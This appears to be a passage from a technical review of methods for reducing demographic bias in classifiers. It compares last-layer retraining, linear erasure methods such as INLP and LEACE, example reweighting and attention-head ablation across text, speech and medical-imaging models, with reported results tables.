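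In an idealized case, the vectors of a woman and a man with the same label are c + g and c − g, where c carries what they share and g carries gender. Their average is c, so the head never sees gender in training. But it will see gender when it classifies individual people later, and nothing so far stops it from reacting. A further term in the loss therefore penalizes the head if its prediction changes when the mix moves from equal parts towards one of the two people. A mix with a share λ of the first person is

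λ(c + g) + (1 − λ)(c − g) = c + (2λ − 1)g,

so at λ = 0.9, the largest value they use, 80% of the gender signal is back in the vector.

The main test was to predict who makes heavy use of health care, using American medical survey data. The bias measure adds the difference in true positive rates between non-white and white people to the difference in false positive rates, so differences with opposite signs would cancel out. It went from −0.210 to −0.099 when Du and colleagues retrained the last two layers, and to −0.076 when they retrained only the last one. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.9% and 83.7%, respectively.

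A separate analysis of census data tested whether the head had changed as intended. It approximated the head with a linear classifier and compared the classifier's direction with that of a gender probe. The cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones, fell from 0.272 to 0.075 after retraining. The new head had largely stopped using "male" as a predictor of high income, although the encoder was the same.

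The method can work without group labels. Du and colleagues can guess the labels from a second classifier that they deliberately make more biased, assuming that it is overconfident about the favoured group. The health care results above used such guesses. Even random group labels moved the measure from −0.210 to −0.163, because some of the random pairs still combined people from different groups.

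Retraining the head on an encoder that had been trained with a penalty for unequal error rates improved the measure further, to −0.049, at an accuracy of 83.4%. All of these networks were image classifiers or small models for tabular data, and the "encoder" in the tabular models was a single layer. The results show that the approach can work, but not how well it would work on a fine-tuned text encoder.

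### Last-layer retraining

Researchers who study spurious correlations have developed a similar fix. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but isn't part of what defines the class. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear in front of water, so a classifier can learn to recognize the background and ignore the bird. Similarly, if most of the blond people in a set of photographs are women, a classifier can learn to use gender to predict hair color.

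Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed training a classifier normally and then refitting only its last layer on a small dataset in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. Their reasoning is that ordinary training gives the encoder the features it needs, but the head weights them badly. They report that this matches or beats methods that need far more computation on standard benchmarks. In large image classifiers, retraining the last layer for a few minutes on a single graphics processor made the models rely much less on backgrounds and textures.

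Later work has looked for conditions where this fails. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, compared ordinary training with SELF, a last-layer method that needs fewer group labels. They used Waterbirds and two face datasets, CelebA and UTKFace. In CelebA the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. In UTKFace the task is to recognize gender, and age is the spurious attribute. The table gives accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, such as blond men.

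| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last-layer method | Ordinary training, severe bias | Last-layer method, severe bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 93.0% | 29.0% | 25.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.9% | 31.7% | 45.6% |
| UTKFace | 74.3% | 65.9% | 31.0% | 0.6% |

Retraining only the last layer improved accuracy on the worst group by 29 points on the original Waterbirds dataset and 36 points on the original CelebA. Under severe bias, where 99.9% of the training images fit the spurious pattern, it helped only on CelebA, and the classifier still got more than half of the worst group wrong there.

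The problem could be that the encoder never learned the right features, or that the last-layer method had too few counterexamples. Another experiment in the same paper suggests the problem is the encoder. Basu and colleagues trained encoders on artificial images balanced across groups, froze them, and then trained only the last layer on the biased real photographs. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 83.9% before this step and 84.1% after it. It was still 81.8% when 99.9% of the real images fit the pattern, so even extremely biased data did little harm to the head when the encoder was good.

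This seems to contradict the occupation results, where a head trained on skewed data brought most of the disparity back, but the training differed in two ways. Basu and colleagues started from a head that had already learned from balanced images, whereas Orgad and colleagues trained a new one. Basu and colleagues also trained the encoder with a loss that pulls images of the same class together. If blond men and blond women end up with similar vectors, even a biased head can't treat them very differently, as the bound on TPR gaps would predict. Basu and colleagues didn't probe the encoder for gender, so this explanation is untested.

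Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and that retraining the head cannot recover them. They train the new classifier on selected features from all the layers and report significant gains for the worst-performing group on several benchmarks. Their classifier bypasses part of the encoder, so its success suggests that some of the bias arises in the later encoder layers.

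How a representation encodes information matters as well as what it encodes. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies whitening, which transforms a representation so that its directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. A linear classifier can then no longer favour an attribute just because that attribute accounts for the largest differences between vectors.

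### When the useful features are entangled with the group

A linear head can ignore a group difference if its weights are at right angles to the direction that separates the groups. How much accuracy this loses depends on the angle between that direction and the one that separates the classes. Suppose two classes are 2 units apart and all other variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear classifier is then 84% accurate. Ignoring the group doesn't reduce accuracy if the two directions are at right angles, but if they are only 30 degrees apart, just 1 unit of class separation is left and accuracy falls to 69%. Retraining only the head can't avoid this loss, but changing the encoder might.

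*SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by repairing the encoder and the head in turn. Following *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), it distinguishes features that are entangled in the encoder from features that the head combines badly. The method starts with a trained classifier and a small dataset balanced by group.

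Yan and colleagues estimate how strongly each weight in the network affects the disparity and how strongly it affects prediction quality. They first freeze the head and fine-tune the encoder to reduce disparity, making the largest changes to weights that matter much more for disparity than for prediction. Then they freeze the encoder, reset the head's most bias-related weights to zero, and fine-tune the head.

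They also tried each of the two steps alone. They tested the classifiers on melanoma recognition using two datasets that were not used in training, one for skin tone and one for gender. The gaps combine differences between groups in true and false positive rates.

| Parts changed | AUC, skin tone test | Gap by skin tone | AUC, gender test | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.586 | 0.159 | 0.788 | 0.031 |
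| Head only | 0.586 | 0.146 | 0.788 | 0.019 |
| Encoder only | 0.605 | 0.125 | 0.787 | 0.021 |
| Encoder, then head | 0.668 | 0.096 | 0.789 | 0.010 |

For skin tone, changing the encoder helped more than changing the head. For gender, the two helped about equally, given that results varied by around 0.015 between runs. Changing both worked best in each case. For skin tone, the combined reduction (0.063) was also larger than the sum of the separate reductions (0.047), which suggests that the head could make better use of the encoder's features once they were repaired.

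The head-only result probably understates how much retraining the head can reduce the disparity. Yan and colleagues typically give prediction most of the weight in the loss at that step and fairness very little, because the full method has already reduced the disparity in the encoder. They also tested another group's last-layer fairness method, which reduced the skin-tone gap to 0.113, smaller than either of their own steps achieved alone, though AUC fell from 0.586 to 0.571.

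The same last-layer method failed to reduce the age gap in classifiers that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The gap between older and younger patients rose from 0.051 to 0.056 with one type of encoder and from 0.048 to 0.061 with another. Changing both the encoder and the head with the method of Yan and colleagues reduced it to 0.025 and 0.042, respectively, although the average improvement with the second encoder is smaller than the variation between runs.

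## Does removing demographic information from the encoder make the classifier fairer?

Removing demographic information from the encoder sometimes makes the classifier fairer, but less reliably than one might expect. Instead of retraining the head, one can remove this information from the encoder's vectors and measure whether output disparities fall. If they do, the head was probably relying on that information. If they don't, either the head wasn't using it or the removal left enough of it for the head to use.

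### Four ways to remove information

Adversarial training changes the encoder while it learns its task. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the representation h. At each step, the encoder's weights shift in a direction that improves the occupation predictions and worsens the adversary's. In effect, the encoder minimizes

L(occupation) − λ L(adversary),

where L is a loss and λ sets how much the adversary counts. This guarantees nothing, because an encoder that defeats its own adversary may still reveal gender to a probe that someone trains later. Shen and colleagues tried to make the removal more thorough with three adversaries that had to rely on different features.

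Iterative projection edits the vectors of a finished encoder. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, INLP:

1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict gender.
2. Remove the part of each vector that lies along w, by replacing h with h − (w · h / w · w) w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until new probes do little better than chance.

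One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each partly reveal gender. But each round removes a dimension, which may also contain useful information. *Shielded Representations* replaces the linear probe with a small neural network. It moves each vector along that network's gradient to roughly where the network would give even odds, so it can also remove information that linear probes miss.

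*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) does linear erasure in a single calculation. It relies on a proof that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when women and men have the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the probe's average loss on the group is therefore at least its loss on that average vector. If both groups have the same average vector, the probe can do no better than giving everyone that vector's score.

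The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall average μ and whiten the vectors (write S for the whitening).
2. Find the direction in which the whitened vectors correlate with gender, and isolate each vector's component along it (write P for this projection).
3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from the original vector:

h′ = h − S⁻¹ P S (h − μ).

For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes one direction. No other linear edit with the same guarantee changes the vectors less, measured by average squared distance. In a test with 18 part-of-speech categories, LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Even after INLP removed 360, a linear probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

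The guarantee covers only linear probes, and it is exact only on the data used to calculate the edit. In the earlier example, male surgeons are at 0 and female surgeons are at −2 and 2. If they were the only people in the data, LEACE would change nothing, because both groups average 0.

Masoudian and colleagues penalize variation within each class, without using demographic labels. For every batch, they calculate each occupation's average vector and blend it with its average from earlier batches. The loss grows with the distance between each biography's vector and its occupation's average, and an extra term trains the head to classify the averages correctly. If all the vectors within each occupation were identical, there would be no TPR gap, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that they will be.

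| Method | Guarantee | What a non-linear probe predicted | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | gender, biographies | 98.0% | 88.6% | Shen and colleagues |
| INLP | linear probes, approximately | gender, biographies | 98.0% | 97.6% | Shen and colleagues |
| LEACE | linear probes, exactly on the fitting data | sex, chest X-rays | 0.998 AUC | 0.994 AUC | Askari and Golnari |
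| Variance penalty | none | gender, biographies without explicit gender words | 67.0% | 59.2% | Masoudian and colleagues |

The variance penalty has the lowest final score, but it started from text with less gender information. On the same text, adversarial training reached 61.9%. Both scores are close to the 60% that occupation alone would give, so the probe found little else about gender. With RoBERTa-base, the penalty lowered the score to 55.6%, which is suspiciously low for an encoder that still predicted occupations with 83.8% accuracy, so the probe probably missed some gender information. Masoudian and colleagues don't report output disparities, so we don't know whether their classifiers became fairer.

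### Erasing gender from biographies

The *LEACE* paper does report disparities, for a linear head on a frozen BERT that predicts the occupations in Bias in Bios:

| Head | Vectors | Accuracy | Root mean square TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original vectors | original | 79.3% | 19.8 points |
| Same head | erased | 77.3% | 8.4 points |
| New head trained on the erased vectors | erased | 78.1% | 15.8 points |

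The paper is ambiguous about which head produced the 8.4 points, but it describes the last result as a refit, so the middle row presumably uses the original head. Erasure more than halved that head's gap and lowered the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women from 0.87 to 0.39. The original head had evidently been using the direction that LEACE removed.

Training a new head on the erased vectors eliminated about two-thirds of the improvement. No linear probe could predict gender from those vectors on the full fitting dataset, but the new head still treated women and men in the same occupation quite differently.

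Erasure did even less for fine-tuned encoders. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) applied INLP to a BERT fine-tuned on the same occupations. The root mean square gap fell from 13.6 to 13.1 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. RLACE, a related method that finds the directions to remove by training an eraser against a probe, also gave 13.1. With DeBERTa, INLP lowered the gap from 13.4 to 12.2 points, which was also too small a change to distinguish from chance. Scrubbing gendered words from the text reduced the gap somewhat more, to 12.3 points for BERT and 10.7 for DeBERTa.

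Orgad and Belinkov suggest that earlier papers found larger improvements because their test sets were not balanced by gender. This is probably not the whole reason, because balancing a test set mostly makes TPR gaps noisier. Fine-tuning may matter more. Shen and colleagues note that the earlier test of INLP used BERT without fine-tuning. Gender is much easier to read linearly from such an encoder. After fine-tuning, linear erasure may have less to remove, while the differences that produce the gaps remain.

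### Equal averages overall, unequal averages within an occupation

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how a gap can survive erasure. LEACE equalizes the average representations of all women and all men, whereas a TPR gap compares women and men with the same occupation. If occupation is correlated with gender, equalizing the overall averages can even create a gap.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and everyone is a surgeon or a nurse. Of the men, 80% are surgeons, and of the women, 20% are. Each vector holds two numbers:

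- The first averages 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, with a standard deviation of 1 and no difference between women and men in the same job.
- The second is 1 for men and −1 for women.

A head that labels people as surgeons when the first number is above 0 correctly identifies 84% of both male and female surgeons. Because more of the men are surgeons, the first number averages 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women. LEACE equalizes these averages by subtracting 0.6 from every man's first number and adding 0.6 to every woman's. Male surgeons then average 0.4 and female surgeons 1.6, so erasing gender creates a 29-point gap, with the same head now identifying 66% of male surgeons and 95% of female surgeons.

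He et al. prove a general version for two classes and two groups. Let β be the share of men who are surgeons minus the share of women who are, and let d be surgeons' average score minus nurses', assumed to be the same for both genders. If women and men have the same overall average score, then within each job the men's average minus the women's must be −βd. In the example, this difference is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2.

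Stronger erasure doesn't solve this. Even if h were completely independent of gender, any score computed from h that still predicted occupation would depend on gender among people with the same occupation, unless β were zero.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages within each class. In the example, women and men in the same job differ only in the second number, so TC-LEACE leaves the first number unchanged and both rates stay at 84%. It needs class labels to calculate the edit but not to apply it. However, gender remains readable to the extent that occupation implies it.

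He and colleagues tested the idea on 19,237 chest X-rays with frozen encoders. They erased a non-demographic attribute, whether the image shows a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure seemed to have worked when all patients were pooled, because the probe then predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost, with a similar amount of leakage within each diagnosis. The study didn't measure TPR gaps, so the effect of TC-LEACE on fairness is still a prediction.

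### Missed diagnoses in younger patients

Askari and Golnari found a clearer benefit in chest X-rays. They used 44,622 images of 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public dataset. With LEACE, they erased sex, race and age together from the vectors of two frozen encoders, BiomedCLIP (trained on biomedical images and text) and RAD-DINO (trained on X-rays). They then trained new heads with one hidden layer each and measured underdiagnosis, which is how often a classifier labels a sick patient's scan "No Finding". The table shows how much higher this rate was than the rate among patients aged 60 to 80, the largest group.

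| Age group | BiomedCLIP, original | BiomedCLIP, erased | RAD-DINO, original | RAD-DINO, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 points | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 points | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 5.1 points |

The under-40 gap shrank in all three runs with BiomedCLIP, and the average AUC for the diagnoses fell by only about 0.02. This may be because younger patients are more often healthy, so a head that can detect youth learns to predict "No Finding" more readily for them. Once the age signal is weaker, the head has to rely more on signs of disease.

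Erasure also left more age information in RAD-DINO than in BiomedCLIP. A non-linear probe for age afterwards had an AUC of 0.692 on RAD-DINO and 0.561, not far above chance, on BiomedCLIP. Heads with a hidden layer can use non-linear information, which would explain why the gap shrank less with RAD-DINO, but two encoders are too few to confirm this.

Patients aged 80 and over did worse. With BiomedCLIP, their underdiagnosis rate went from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it. Equalizing averages across all patients could cause this reversal, as it did for the surgeons, if older patients are more often ill. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed.

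The design has two weaknesses. Askari and Golnari calculated the erasure on all patients, including those in the test set, because they wanted to analyse the models rather than propose a remedy. They also didn't compare the erasure with erasing random directions, so general damage to the vectors may account for a small part of the change.

### Leakage and fairness across eight methods

Shen and colleagues asked whether classifiers with less demographic information are fairer in general. They compared eight ways of training a classifier on two tasks, predicting sentiment from tweets in two dialects of English and predicting occupations from biographies. For both tasks, they froze a pre-trained text encoder and trained another network on top of it. They then trained a non-linear probe on that network's last hidden layer and called the probe's accuracy "leakage".

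| Method | Leakage, tweets | Gap, tweets | Leakage, biographies | Gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 points | 98.0% | 14.9 points |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 points | 97.6% | 11.4 points |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 points | 88.6% | 9.4 points |
| Resampling by group | 88.4% | 9.4 points | 98.0% | 10.5 points |
| Loss adjusted by group | 85.7% | 9.9 points | 97.2% | 11.6 points |
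| Group as an explicit input | 100.0% | 9.9 points | 100.0% | 9.6 points |
| Contrastive, across all classes | 54.2% | 11.9 points | 76.3% | 15.7 points |
| Contrastive, within each class | 80.1% | 15.9 points | 84.9% | 14.8 points |

The gaps are root mean squares over the classes. Shen and colleagues designed the contrastive methods, which pull together the vectors of people with the same task label and mix the vectors of different demographic groups.

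On the tweets, giving the classifier the author's group directly reduced the gap about as much as adversarial training did. On the biographies, the contrastive method across all classes removed more gender information than any other method but left a slightly larger gap than ordinary training did. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the number of occupations (28), because contrastive training worked better when they used fewer classes.

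They also calculated the correlation between low leakage and small gaps. It was 0.07 for the tweets and −0.22 for the biographies, where less leakage went with slightly less fairness. To get these figures, they grouped the methods into five families, fitted a normal distribution to each family's runs, and drew 20,000 simulated results from each. Simulating so many results makes the correlations look more precise than five families can justify.

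A correlation near zero also doesn't mean that removal never helps, because some of the methods weren't designed to remove demographic information and narrowed the gap by changing which examples counted most in training. The table does show that a classifier can become fairer while its leakage stays the same, and that it can lose a good deal of demographic information without becoming fairer.

The leakage scores cover all classes together, so they may hide leakage within individual classes. For the contrastive method on tweets, a gap of 11.9 points means that the best possible probe would detect dialect with a balanced accuracy of at least 56% in at least one sentiment class. That is above the overall leakage of 54.2%, so either the probe used to measure leakage missed some dialect information or dialect was easier to detect within that class.

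### Down-weighting easy examples

In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov approach the problem through the training examples. While the main classifier is being fine-tuned, a second classifier looks at each example's representation and predicts whether the main one will get the answer right. If it can tell this without knowing the task, the example probably contains a simple shortcut, so the method reduces its weight in the loss to

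(1 − p)^γ,

where p is the probability that the second classifier gave to the correct outcome and γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual weight. The second classifier's own training doesn't affect the encoder. In a variant that requires demographic labels, the second classifier predicts gender or race instead.

With both versions, demographic information became harder to extract from BERT as γ increased, although the compression values were noisy. The effects on output disparity were mixed:

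| BERT fine-tuned with | Gap, sentiment | Gap, occupations | Correlation of gaps with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 26.7 points | 13.6 points | 0.81 |
| BLIND | 24.0 points | 13.7 points | 0.69 |
| Variant with demographic labels | 12.4 points | 12.2 points | 0.60 |

In occupation classification, BLIND weakened the link between the gender gaps and the gender balance of jobs but did not shrink the gaps, and it lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 82.6%. The variant that uses demographic labels weakened the link and shrank the gaps, with 83.4% accuracy.

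This suggests that information and disparity can fall together. But Orgad and Belinkov report disparities only for the strength they selected, whereas they report compression for a range of strengths, so the two measures may not fall together across that range. Reweighting the examples also changes what the head learns, so the fairer predictions could come from the head, with the drop in demographic information as a side effect.

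### Changing a probe's reading in speech models

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) tests a more direct intervention in speech recognition. It uses three frozen models, Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which transcribe some groups of speakers less accurately than others. In one layer, the researchers shifted the worse-served speakers' vectors towards those of a better-served group, using either the difference between the two groups' average vectors or the direction of a linear probe. This steering tests whether the later parts of the model respond to the feature that the probe detects, but it doesn't remove any information.

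After trying many settings, Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 of them. In nine, the word error rate fell by more than chance would explain, but always by less than 0.7 percentage points. The largest improvement was for Spanish speakers with HuBERT, whose error rate fell from 11.96% to 11.27%. The gap with English speakers had been 8.7 points. The test had only 36 Spanish speakers' clips.

Large changes in the probe's output often had little effect on transcription. In one wav2vec 2.0 setting, the share of male speakers' clips that a probe classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87% in the next layer, while the word error rate rose only slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. The probe's output had almost returned to normal by the last layer, so the later layers may have undone the change. A Whisper setting gives stronger evidence because the shift persisted to the end of the encoder. There, 96.5%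 of the clips were still on the other side of the probe's boundary, but errors fell by only 0.24 points.

The steering vector was the same for every clip and every moment of speech, which is a crude way to imitate another group, and a more selective edit might have worked better. But if the gender direction had been an important cause of Whisper's errors, moving nearly all the clips across it should have had a larger effect.

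### Where in the encoder is the information that affects predictions?

Erasure at the last layer treats the encoder as a single block. Other researchers have looked for which layers or attention heads supply the demographic information a classifier uses. Attention heads are part of the encoder, so switching one off does not change the classification head.

In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT on about 217,000 biographies or a subset of them. DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers and is trained to imitate it. One training set had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and another of the same size kept the original imbalance. The average gap between women and men was 0.42 after training on the unbalanced set and 0.13 after training on the balanced one. The biographies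 apparently kept their pronouns, so this supports Orgad and colleagues' finding that balancing can work when the encoder and head train together.

They then compared the two versions layer by layer, expecting the layer responsible for the bias to differ most. The upper layers differed more than the lower ones, but two models trained on the same kind of data with different random seeds differed almost as much, and the small extra difference was similar in every layer.

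Next, they switched off BERT's attention heads by number, so each test disabled the heads with the same number in every layer at once. This mattered most for rare occupations with a strong gender imbalance, where the gap changed a good deal depending on which heads were off. When they fine-tuned the model again, different heads mattered. Head 5 in one layer has no special connection to head 5 in another, so the experiment could easily miss a single influential head.

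*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* tested individual heads and did find one. The model had 384 attention heads, and the task was to recognize 42 professions in 25,416 photographs. CLIP had no trained classification head here. It compared each image's vector with the vectors of the professions' text descriptions and chose the closest match.

Before any change, the model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. The researchers measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 if the relationship is as strong as possible. The method picked out four attention heads in the last three layers. Replacing their output with its average had these effects on the photographs of doctors:

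| Attention heads replaced | Cramér's V | Female doctors recognized | Male doctors recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4% | 37.2% |
| One head in the last layer | 0.237 | 26.3% | 38.3% |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 38.3% |

The single head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the reduction. Across all professions the effect was much smaller (V fell from 0.381 to 0.362), but replacing random heads from the same layers had no effect on average. Overall accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%.

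Recognition of nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model now labelled more of them as doctors. The paper describes this as bias moving from one class to the other. That may well be right, but the paper doesn't report the new nurse results separately for women and men, so some of the loss could be ordinary confusion between two similar jobs.

Age gave a different result. Replacing the three heads that ranked highest for age barely changed the overall figure, which went from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest disparity was for guards, where the model recognized 89.3% of young people and 44.8% of older ones, and this gap widened slightly. Age information may be spread over many parts of the encoder, or the ranking method may not find it. The test also included only 29 older guards, too few to detect small changes in the gap for guards.

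The results for BERT and CLIP may differ more because of the experiments than because of the models. Leteno and colleagues did not test attention heads one at a time. Fine-tuning may also change which heads matter, whereas CLIP kept its pre-trained weights.

### When removal helps

Removing demographic information from the encoder can narrow the gap between groups only if the classification head was using that information. The improvement lasts only if the head can't learn to use a proxy instead, such as wording that differs between women and men in the same job. Researchers can test the first condition by running the original head on the encoder's vectors after the removal, and the second by training a new head on those vectors.

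Frozen BERT met the first condition on Bias in Bios but not the second, since the new head brought the gap back to 15.8 points. Askari and Golnari trained new heads after erasure, so their result for patients under 40 meets the second condition. Where a proxy remains, balancing the head's training data makes the head less likely to rely on it. If erasure also lowers accuracy, a matched comparison like Sharma's can help show whether the head has lost a shortcut or real signs of disease.
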